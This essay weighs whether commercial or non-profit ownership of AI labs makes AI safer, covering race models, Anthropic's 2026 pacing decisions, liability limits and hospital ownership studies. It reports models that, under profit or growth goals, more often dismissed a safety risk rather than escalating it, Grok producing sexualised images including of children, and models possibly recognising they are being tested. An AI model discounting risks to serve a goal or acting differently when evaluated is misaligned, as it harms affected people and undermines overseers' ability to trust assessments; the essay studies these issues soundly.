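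The models' written reasoning suggests how this happened. They mentioned the risk in more than 99% of trials, whatever their instructions. Without the profit goal, 56% of the reasoning cited money as a reason to escalate, for example because a lawsuit would cost more than an investigation. With the goal, this fell to 46%, and the share that cited money to dismiss the concern rose from 24% to 36%. This resembles the second premise of the argument against profit, that under a profit goal moral reasons count only when they affect returns. However, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its answer, so the change in recommendations is better evidence than the explanations.

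The effect varied widely between models. Three of the eight, made by Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, showed almost no change in how readily they accepted the reassuring interpretation, while OpenAI's o4-mini became about 21 percentage points more likely to accept it. In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini shrank from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned for longer. All eight models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

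A further test of 3,240 trials on four models matters more for comparing companies with charities. In this test, So removed the advice about escalating too much or too little and changed only the objective. The table shows how much more often the models accepted the reassuring interpretation with an objective than without one.

| Objective | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Maximise efficiency | +9.7 |
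| Maximise growth | +9.7 |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 |
| Use sound business judgment | +7.2 |
| Profit and safety together | +6.4 |
| Safety only | +0.6 |

Goals of efficiency and growth shifted the models' judgment about as much as profit did, and charities pursue both. A non-profit lab that told its staff to grow quickly, or to get the most out of every donated dollar, might encourage the same habit of explaining away bad news. The small gaps between the first five rows could easily be due to chance, so the table does not show that efficiency is worse than profit, or that adding safety to a profit goal helps.

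The models were no more cautious with a safety goal than with no goal. This evidence suggests that giving an organisation a safety mission does less for safety than avoiding commercial targets that conflict with it. A charity that has a safety mission but judges its managers by revenue should therefore be concerned.

This is limited evidence about organisations, because the experiment tested models, and organisations contain people with consciences, careers and colleagues. Meridian was also a company in every trial, and the assistant reported to its chief financial officer, so a model told to maximise growth may well have assumed that growth meant sales. To test the non-profit form, somebody would have to repeat the experiment with an assistant at a charity and see whether "growth" had the same effect.

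### A race without money

Rivalry alone could produce an unsafe outcome. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how in *Racing to the precipice* (2013), using a mathematical model of several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a skill level, which in the simplest version is a random number between 0 and 1. Each team also chooses a safety level, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety takes time, so a team's speed is its skill level minus its safety level. The fastest team wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals its safety level. If a team chose 0.8 and won, there would be a 20% chance of disaster.

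A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If another team wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the team minds a rival's victory. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call this enmity. When *e* is 0, a team is equally happy whoever wins safely, and when *e* is 1, it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams know neither their own skill nor their rival's. If *e* is 0 and both aim for complete safety, each gets a payoff of 1 for certain. If one team cut its safety to 0.8, it would win 68% of the time instead of 50%, but it does not care about winning as such, and it would introduce a risk of disaster. Its expected payoff would fall to (0.68 × 0.8) + (0.32 × 1), or about 0.86, so neither team has a reason to reduce its safety.

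Now let *e* be 1. If both teams are completely safe, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to 0.68, which outweighs the added danger and raises its expected payoff to 0.68 × 0.8, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach a safety level of 0.5. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.25, half what it had when both were safe, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

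For values of *e* in between, the equilibrium safety level in this two-team case is 1 ÷ (2*e*), up to a maximum of 1. Both teams therefore choose complete safety when enmity is mild, with *e* at 0.5 or less. At 0.6 they choose about 0.83, and at 0.8 about 0.63.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can make the race more dangerous, and so can knowing more about everyone's skill. Suppose both teams know that one leads by 0.2, and *e* is 1. The leader can't raise its safety level above 0.2 without risking its lead, because its rival could then drop all precautions and overtake it. The average lead in this version is a third, so the average chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds.

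The model does not include money. The teams could be companies, charities or governments, and the result depends on how much they mind losing. But profit might be one reason they mind. Suppose pride and mutual distrust would give the staff of two labs an *e* of 0.6, and shareholders who would lose their investment if the rival won raise it to 0.8. The chance of disaster would rise from 17% to 38%. On these invented figures, turning both labs into charities would remove more than half of the danger. If national rivalry already kept *e* at 1, converting them would not reduce the danger.

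The model simplifies a lot. Its teams choose once and cannot talk to each other, one of them wins everything, and safety only slows them down. Real labs release many models, and a reputation for reliable products may bring them customers. These simplifications affect how much danger we should expect from a race, but not whether that danger can arise among teams with no interest in profit.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, makes a similar argument about a wider class of problems. It lists five conditions under which actors collectively harm themselves. There must be several actors, their choices must hurt one another, each must gain by pressing ahead whatever the others do, all must be better off if everyone holds back, and an agreement to hold back must be hard to enforce. A profit motive is not one of the conditions. Dasdan's example involving states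 is the war between Russia and Ukraine, where he reports that both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on weapons. Countries at war are an extreme case, since hardly anyone at an AI lab wants its competitors destroyed.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Officials blamed contaminated meat. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues investigated in the early 1990s and concluded in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that anthrax had escaped into the air from a military microbiology facility. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the facility. Farm animals had died farther along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction shortly before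 the outbreak.

Ken Alibek, who later helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme and then moved to the United States, gave his account of the cause in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). He wrote that workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe and left a note about it, but nobody recorded this in the official logbook, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter. Alibek was not there, so the details may be wrong. If they are right, the cause was the kind of carelessness that could happen in any factory.

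The facility had no shareholders and sold nothing, but Soviet leaders were competing with the United States and suspected the Americans of keeping a secret programme of their own. Secrecy also protected the facility from newspapers, lawsuits and inspectors. The leak shows that dangerous work can go badly wrong without a profit motive. It is also consistent with the view that rivalry does harm, but it doesn't show that rivalry caused the missing filter or that states are generally more careless than companies.

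The size of the AI race still seems to depend on profit. Governments and donors might never have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI on their own, and a smaller race would probably leave more time for safety. That supports having had less commercial investment from the start, but it is a weaker reason to expect that one lab would slow down if it became a charity today.

### Anthropic's refusal to slow down alone

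Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 is a useful test, because the company has explained its reasons at length. It had promised to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe, but it dropped this promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that promises by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

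In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to taking the first step on its own, but Amodei wrote that the second required coordination across the industry.

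Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as willing to take only one of the three steps by itself, the one involving evaluators. The company's share prospectus fits this. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes a warning to investors that the company's safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept no such limits. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning does not prove that this fear governs Anthropic's decisions. But it is about losing ground to competitors, not merely about the expense of safety.

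Other figures in the prospectus make it harder to separate rivalry from profit. According to Yeni Safak, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, and the company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay even if business is poor. A lab with the same commitments, and with customers who want the newest model, would lose a great deal of income if it fell behind, even if it had no shareholders.

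Amodei qualified the refusal at the end of November, when he announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So Anthropic will slow down alone to some extent, though it chose a delay shorter than the lead it might lose.

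Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* replies that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because only the company knew the original date. The post adds that the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. It concedes that a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so some delay probably took place.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the news about its six-week training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If investors were what kept Anthropic from slowing down, one might expect the shares to have fallen. But Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. At most, it suggests that they did not regard six weeks as a serious loss.

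A better clue is that Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, but wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. If the company minded only the income it lost while waiting, it should dislike the longer wait even if its rivals had to wait too. Its support for a general rule suggests that it mainly fears falling behind them, which is what we would expect if competition is the cause.

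A less generous explanation is that companies that slow down together may all make more money, because none of them has to spend so heavily to keep up, and small competitors may be unable to afford to comply with the new rules. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes this accusation against Anthropic. On that view, a company interested in profit would ask for limits on everyone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of technology executives, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He describes the present situation as a race for market share and investors' cash, and does not trust the company currently winning it to set the pace.

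American competition law is similarly strict about agreements between rivals. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI down. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an exemption from competition law. Becoming charities would not exempt the labs, because the Supreme Court applied the Sherman Act to a non-profit, the National Collegiate Athletic Association, in 1984.

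Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic also adds to the rivalry, because its attempt to lead by example requires it to stay near the front, which encourages others to go faster. Each lab can then point to the rest as its reason for hurrying. A charity that wanted to set an example from the frontier would have the same effect.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This reason has no obvious connection with shareholders. In the race model, it is a high *e* towards China, and the leaders of a charity could feel it just as strongly.

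His position towards OpenAI and Google is more revealing. A lab that cared only about its mission should be content if one of them built powerful AI safely, so its *e* towards them should be close to zero. Anthropic's shareholders would have reason to mind, because they would lose money. If Anthropic hurries to stay ahead of its American competitors, either its leaders doubt that those competitors would be safe, or they want to win for some reason other than the mission, such as profit or pride. Non-profit status would help only to the extent that the motive is profit.

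## The argument that market pressure makes AI safer

Profit also gives a lab a reason to be careful. If Claude deleted a bank's records, Anthropic could lose the bank's business, face a lawsuit and find it harder to sell to other banks. Some people think that this kind of pressure does more for safety than good intentions do, and that companies are therefore better placed than charities to make AI safe. Their argument has four premises:

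1. Unsafe products cost companies money through lawsuits, fines and lost customers.
2. Paying customers give an organisation faster feedback than donors do.
3. Only investors can pay for frontier models.
4. A company at the frontier can set safety standards that others copy.

Different people defend different parts of this argument. Supporters of safety start-ups, who published several essays in 2026 urging researchers to found companies, rely mostly on the claims about costs and feedback. OpenAI said it created a commercial subsidiary in 2019 because it needed capital. Anthropic's founders have long hoped that rivals would copy a careful company at the frontier.

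### Safeguards that came after the harm

Supporters of start-ups often compare AI safety with cybersecurity. As break-ins became more expensive for their victims, businesses began to pay for protection, and companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks grew large by selling it. American nuclear plants also seem to have benefited from market pressure, since a shutdown costs the owner money. Supporters also cite the chatbots Grok and Character.AI as evidence that AI companies act when harm becomes expensive.

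In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people, including children, in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had reached a similar figure by extrapolating from a sample.

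X at first held users responsible. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes the company's warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. In January, Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue. That month, X limited image generation to paying subscribers and announced technical blocks.

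The pressure took effect late and only in part. Users had reported Grok removing women's clothing from pictures as early as May 2025. According to Vergnolle, none of the three annual risk reports X had written under European law assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". After the January changes, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people when told they had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*.

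Ofcom (2026) had still not decided by October whether X had broken the law, but it had obtained some improvements, such as more consistent age checks for pornography on X. According to UA.News' *Ofcom probes X over online safety laws*, the separate Grok service stopped British users from creating or viewing pornographic content. The scandal does not seem to have deterred investors much. SpaceX, which by then included xAI, raised $85.7 billion in its June share sale, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. But buyers were also paying for a rocket business, and nobody knows what they would have paid without the scandal.

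Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with one of them, and his mother sued the company that October. The company announced new protections for minors at about the same time. After more families sued, it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, and it agreed to settle several of the cases in January 2026.

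The ban on open-ended chats supports the first premise better than anything in the Grok case, because the company lost some of its most devoted users over it. The company probably would not have imposed the ban without lawsuits and political pressure. Still, both companies added their main safeguards after people had been hurt.

A defender can reply that lawsuits are meant mainly to deter other companies. A developer that watched Character.AI settle has a reason to protect teenagers before anything goes wrong. If it does, there is no scandal to report, so a list of scandals will always understate the effect of market pressure. This seems right for harms that begin small and recur. It is less reassuring about a harm whose first instance could be a catastrophe, because companies would have no earlier lawsuit to learn from.

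### When the harm is larger than the company

A company cannot lose more in lawsuits than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could cause an accident that does $1,000 billion of harm, and a safeguard would cut the chance of this from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard would prevent $5 billion of harm on average, but to the company's owners it is worth only 0.5% of the $100 billion they could lose, or $0.5 billion. If it costs $2 billion, a company that considers only profit will not buy it, even if the courts work perfectly.

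The table shows how the same safeguard's value changes with the size of the accident.

| Harm from the accident | Value of the safeguard to society | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $10,000 billion | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |

As long as the company can pay for the harm, its interests match society's. Once the harm exceeds $100 billion, any further harm makes no difference to its owners. The premise about lawsuits is therefore much stronger for faulty products than for catastrophes.

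The leading labs are now worth more than the company in this example. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of their first day of trading in November 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). But that price reflects expected future profits, and a terrible accident would destroy most of those expectations. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, which victims could collect more easily, came to about $132 billion at the end of September, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

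Suppose the organisation is instead a charity with the same $100 billion. Its victims still cannot collect more than it has, so the safeguard still protects only $0.5 billion of its own money. Changing the legal form does not close the gap and might widen it, since a few American states limit what people can recover from charities.

The non-distribution constraint does help in one respect. A company might pay its shareholders $40 billion in dividends before the accident. That would leave $60 billion for the victims, and the safeguard would then be worth only $0.3 billion to the company. A charity could not pay dividends, although it could spend the money or give it away.

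Directors of either organisation would buy the $2 billion safeguard if they weighted the other $4.5 billion of harm at least a third as heavily as their own losses. As with the two imaginary labs, only the company's directors would have to defend the expense to shareholders.

Some shareholders would support buying the safeguard. Suppose an investment fund owns 1% of every listed company, and other listed companies would bear $500 billion of the harm. The safeguard would save the fund $30 million on average, and the fund's share of the cost would be $20 million, so it should favour the purchase. It is less clear whether funds with thousands of holdings look into a lab's precautions.

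Governments could try to close the gap with compulsory insurance. An insurer that had to pay the full $1,000 billion would charge either a company or a charity about $5 billion less once the safeguard was in place. But it would be difficult to find an insurer that could pay such a sum.

### Safety along a supply chain

Most AI accidents are far smaller than catastrophes, and the companies responsible can usually pay for the damage. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, asks how much companies that care only about profit would spend to prevent these smaller accidents. The paper does not cover catastrophic risks.

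Tsoy's mathematical model has one provider, which develops an AI model, and several competing firms that build products with it. In the example, the firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency faces a fine or a damaged reputation, while the provider bears no direct loss. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) similarly describes a real market in which the company that deploys a model is responsible for the model's mistakes.

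Decisions happen in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency chooses how much extra safety training to give its own chatbot.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

At every step, each company anticipates what the others will do later. An agency's cost per sale is

c = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

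Here *k* is the amount of safety data that the agency collects and *n* is the provider's amount. The cost would be *a* with perfect training, and *b* measures how much poor training adds to it. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data helps an agency less than data about its own customers. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents fall as data accumulates.

An agency that spends more on safety has fewer accidents to pay for, so each sale costs it less and it can sell more. Some of its new customers would otherwise have gone to another agency, so winning them benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole. If the agencies set a safety budget jointly, they would therefore spend less on safety than they do when they compete.

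Suppose there are five agencies, β is 1, and the similarity of their services is 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1. If the agencies do some training of their own, the formulas give each chatbot about 53% more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit. That is still about 3% less than would maximise the sum of the industry's profit and customers' gains from cheaper travel, and this measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers.

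However, more competitors do not necessarily make the chatbots safer. On the same assumptions, moving from two agencies to five reduces each chatbot's safety training by about 17%, because each agency makes fewer sales and so saves less from the training.

The provider's safety training improves all five chatbots at once, but the provider is paid only through fees, and it has already spent the money on training by the time it bargains over those fees. If bargaining gives it half of the benefit, it will stop training when another dollar would bring the agencies less than $2 of benefit, although the industry would gain from any dollar that brought more than $1. With flat subscription fees and ρ at 0.5, the provider does only about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. The agencies would all gain by paying it to do more, but they bargain separately.

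In this case the agencies make up the difference with their own training, so the chatbots are no less safe, but five agencies pay for work that the provider could have done once. Real businesses may be less able to do this extra training. Observer's article describes most companies buying AI as poorly prepared to use it at scale.

Regulation can raise safety in Tsoy's model. A minimum standard for the chatbots has no effect if the agencies would have met it anyway, but a higher one makes them do more training and may lead the provider to do more too. If the standard applies to the provider's model instead, the agencies may cut back their training, but the total does not fall. Larger fines also increase safety. These measures all reduce profits, so a very strict rule could make agencies give up the chatbot or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies avoid that problem, but taxpayers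 pay for them.

Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes nothing, because the provider raises its fees to cover it. However, adding new liability does increase safety, as long as more training can prevent the accidents. Developers may soon find out how much new liability they face. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm.

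Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which looks optimistic after the Grok investigation. Providers in Tsoy's model also gain nothing by releasing their AI first, so adding rivals lowers the fees but leaves safety unchanged. The result therefore doesn't contradict the argument that rivalry between labs is dangerous, because it covers a part of the market where being first matters less.

Every company in the model maximises profit, so even where market pressure works fairly well, companies leave some useful safety training undone because it would earn them too little. A non-profit provider could spend its surplus on that training. A charity or public institute could contribute to it without selling an AI model, by giving safety data to every developer.

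### What customers notice

The second premise is that companies learn things from their customers that grant-funded researchers may not. A researcher who lives on grants can spend years on a problem that no developer has, as long as she keeps persuading grantmakers that it matters. A company that sells a useless monitoring tool will find out when its customers do not renew. If it goes bankrupt, others can learn from the failure, whereas a research programme that nobody uses may end without anyone learning from it. A company that works inside its customers' computer systems also sees attacks and faults that outsiders never hear about.

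The main objection is that customers reward what they notice. A bank notices a model's price, its speed and many of its wrong answers. According to Observer's article, several models do most business tasks equally well, and the cheapest wins. The bank has little reason to ask whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon, and no practical way to find out how it behaves when nobody is testing it. Even developers struggle with this. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus called a model's potential to know that it was being tested a "significant limitation" on safety assessments.

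Sales figures can also be a misleading measure of whether a product does good. Anthropic estimated that between 5% and 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Those customers found the product useful, but Anthropic didn't want them to use it that way.

Donors, like customers, can hardly check what they paid for, and a charity may learn to produce papers and talks that impress them. But most donors to AI safety at least want the public to be safer, while a customer mainly wants a good product. Customers give faster feedback than donors, which is useful when the customer would suffer the harm. For example, a shop will notice if its chatbot insults people and will pay to fix it. When the harm falls on strangers, quick feedback from customers may lead a company to work on something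 other than preventing it.

### Companies that sell safety

This disagreement matters to people deciding whether to found a safety charity or a safety company. Such a company might sell software that monitors AI agents for dangerous actions, blocks attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, or tests a hospital's AI system before doctors use it.

Supporters say that a product spreads more easily than a research paper. An executive who would never read about a new safety method may buy software that contains it. Once a product exists, a government can also require companies to use it, which is harder when the method exists only on paper. Safety companies could work at many points between the developer and the final user, much as payment processors, card networks and banks all look for fraud.

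Supporters of this argument also worry that charities depend on too few donors. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 ended a charitable fund that had given AI safety projects about $32 million in less than a year. A start-up that loses one investor can approach many others. It can also offer its staff shares, and if it succeeds, its founders may use their wealth to pay for more safety work.

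Critics reply that more money doesn't help an organisation that is doing the wrong work. They think customers distort a company's priorities much more than donors distort a charity's. The founders of a safety start-up might accept a contract for something less relevant to safety because they need the income, then hire salespeople who find more such contracts. Each step would be easy to justify, and after a few years the company might be selling ordinary software. Some critics also fear that tools which make AI more reliable will help the labs develop it faster.

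Supporters answer that labs race for money and national advantage, and would do so with or without better safety tools. This is only partly convincing, because unreliable models are harder to sell, so a tool that fixes them increases the reward for building the next one. Their stronger argument is that research organisations also drift from their original purpose, towards prestigious publications and larger budgets. Neither side has counted how many safety companies and charities kept to theirs.

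It is also uncertain how much difference a start-up makes. If many customers would pay for a tool, another company may soon build it, so the founder's contribution is to make it available earlier. Six months could matter when AI is improving quickly, and supporters add that obvious products can go unbuilt for years. But work that has no buyer, such as studying whether models might conceal their aims, is the least likely to happen without a charity, unless a law creates a buyer for it.

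### The cost of staying at the frontier

The third premise has the best evidence. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Its November share sale raised about $79.4 billion more, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) adds a private sale of $26 billion involving companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The total is close to $250 billion.

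The company has promised to spend far more than that. Infobae reports that the prospectus, as amended in November, lists contracts and leases worth $895.4 billion, almost all for data centres and chips, with some payments due as late as 2045. About $213.8 billion of this is not firm, because it depends on financing, permits or rights to cancel. But $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months of the end of September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

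OpenAI's plans are similar in size. Geo News' *Anthropic to use Google's AI chips worth tens of billions* (2025) reported that OpenAI had signed deals for about 26 gigawatts of computing capacity, which might cost more than $1 trillion.

Charities have never spent anything close to what Anthropic now spends on computing. It spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, most of it on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That is about 175 times what OpenAI, then still a charity, reported spending in all of 2018.

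A charity could conceivably have reached the frontier with a large gift and paying customers, which complicates the argument. At the end of June, Anthropic had used only about $9.4 billion of the money it had raised, partly because its revenue had grown so fast. A very rich donor could give that much, and a non-profit may sell its services.

A charity would have had trouble getting the chips, though. Suppliers build capacity years ahead and want to know that the buyer will be able to pay. They can believe Anthropic's promises because it has billions unspent. A charity could borrow, but it would have no shareholders to absorb losses before its lenders did, and it could not offer anyone a share of the profits for taking the risk. Governments could also pay, but only investors have done so on this scale.

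Frontier development is also only one kind of work that matters for safety. Testing models, inventing safety methods and advising governments cost much less, and the third premise gives no reason to prefer a company for that work.

### What investors and suppliers get in return

Many critics accept that frontier labs need investors and see this dependence as the problem. Whoever supplies the money gains leverage over the lab and may use it when safety becomes expensive.

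In Anthropic's case the leverage comes mainly from contracts, since its founders control most ordinary shareholder votes. Google, Amazon and Microsoft own part of the company, rent it computers, resell its models and develop competing ones. Anthropic warned investors that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its interests, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic must pay all three for agreed minimum amounts of computing even if it uses less.

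Anthropic's agreement with the chip designer Broadcom shows how such a contract can penalise delay. Anthropic may pay some of its equipment leases by issuing up to $42 billion in debt that Broadcom can convert into shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, that would cost about $1.7 billion more each year. If holding back a new model for safety reasons reduced its revenue, Anthropic might have to pay this extra interest as well as losing sales.

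Amodei rejected the objection on the day of the share sale. He promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe and, according to Hindustan Times, said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure". He argued that the sale strengthened the company's finances and therefore its resolve. This argument has some merit, because a lab with plenty of cash can survive a delay that would ruin a poorer one. But the money also supports larger commitments. The Indian Express reports that the draft prospectus called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models necessary to stay competitive.

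Investors could in principle insist on more safety, but they would have little information for judging which labs are careful. Anthropic's draft prospectus had to list risks, and Mint counts 88 of them, starting with models that behave in ways nobody intended. No law forces a charity to give potential donors such a document. Yet Anthropic did not disclose in the draft how much it spends on safety research, and it called the returns on that spending unclear, according to The Indian Express. The company separately said that safety took 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development in one sample week in July.

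A non-profit lab that signed the same contracts would face the same pressure from suppliers. It would be freer than Anthropic only if it needed less computing power or got it from someone who did not care about sales.

### Standards that other companies copy

Supporters of the fourth premise cite Volvo, which let other carmakers use its patent for the three-point seat belt. A charity could have recommended a better belt, but Volvo could put one in a car and show that drivers would accept it. Anthropic's founders hoped to do something similar for AI. In September 2023 the company published a policy that called for stronger precautions as models gained more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

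The order of events suggests influence, although governments were asking all of the companies for such policies at the time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had also helped to develop the idea behind the standard. It needed a developer willing to adopt the policy first, but it could contribute without being a developer itself.

Companies also copy each other's lack of restraint, as Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause suggests. Publishing a framework costs little, so a rival can match it without losing ground, but keeping a promise to stop training is expensive and may let others overtake the company. A leading company's example is therefore most likely to spread when the precaution is cheap or helps to sell the product. Even Volvo's seat belt, which was cheap and effective, became universal only after governments required it.

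## What ownership changed in hospitals, nursing homes and nuclear plants

AI labs are too few and too new to show whether legal form affects safety, but in health care, charities and companies have both done the same work for decades. Gupta, Howell and colleagues report in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2021) that about 70% of American nursing homes are for-profit, compared with fewer than a third of hospitals. Nuclear plants are a useful contrast because about half of America's reactors moved from regulated prices to open markets.

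### Why a non-profit might skimp less

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) asked in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* why even a selfish founder might choose a legal form that stops her from pocketing the profits. In their model, she chooses the form, sells a service at an agreed price, and only then decides how good to make it. Parents who pay a nursery in advance, for example, risk the owner later replacing a good teacher with a cheaper one. They cannot sue, because no court can verify the quality.

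Each unit of quality that the founder leaves out costs her an amount *b* in guilt or lost reputation, but it also saves money. The owner of a company keeps every dollar saved. The non-profit founder can only spend it on perks such as a nicer office or a shorter working day, and a dollar of perks is worth *d* to her, where *d* is less than 1. If c′(q) is the cost of adding one more unit of quality, she stops adding quality when

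company: c′(q) = b

non-profit: c′(q) = b ÷ d

Suppose the first unit of quality costs $10, the second $20, the third $30 and so on. If *b* is $30 and *d* is 0.5, the company provides three units and the non-profit provides six.

The non-profit's advantage disappears if *d* is 1, which means the founder values what the organisation can buy as much as she values cash. It also disappears if *b* is zero. Both founders then skimp as much as they can, as *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* predicts.

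Reputation and competition can make the non-profit form unnecessary too. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that patients can easily change doctors or get a second opinion, and that doctors' practices are usually for-profit. *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form* (Vlassopoulos, 2009) extends their model to repeated dealings and finds that founders prefer the for-profit form when they can sustain a reputation.

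High profits also discourage founders from choosing the non-profit form. Suppose buyers will pay $100 more for each unit of quality they expect, and the non-profit in the example would earn a surplus of $480, giving its founder perks worth $240 to her. If she founded a company instead, buyers would expect three fewer units of quality and pay $300 less, but costs would be $150 lower, so the company would earn $330. The poorer quality would bother her as much as losing $90, so she would again end up with the equivalent of $240. If the business is any more profitable, she will choose a company.

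The model also assumes that the founder cannot collect the money as a non-profit and then take it out by converting to a company. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law made this fairly difficult, though they acknowledged some abuses.

The model predicts that non-profits will do better where buyers cannot see or punish poor quality, and that ownership will matter less elsewhere. This is difficult to test because researchers often struggle to measure quality that a court cannot verify, so many studies count deaths instead.

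### Hospitals

In 2002 Devereaux and colleagues pooled 14 American studies that compared deaths at for-profit and private non-profit hospitals. Adults at for-profit hospitals were 2.0% more likely to die (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 3.8%), according to *Does Ownership Matter?*, an overview of research on health-care ownership. If 100 of every 1,000 patients would die at a non-profit hospital, about 102 would die at a for-profit one. For-profit care also cost 19% more (interval 7% to 33%), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that owners' incentives make hospitals cheaper.

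The studies adjusted for recorded differences between patients and between hospitals, such as how ill the patients were. But the gap is only 2%, so a small unrecorded difference in patients' health could account for all of it.

*Does Ownership Matter?* reports that patients at for-profit dialysis centres were 9% more likely to die than those at non-profit centres. *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* looked at hospital admissions instead, and found that patients at non-profit centres had 4% fewer after adjusting for age, race, sex and time on dialysis. The difference disappeared after further adjustments for region, how long the centre had had the same owner, and whether patients had seen a kidney specialist before starting dialysis. Patients who get specialist care early may be more likely to end up at non-profit centres. The admissions result does not rule out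 a difference in deaths.

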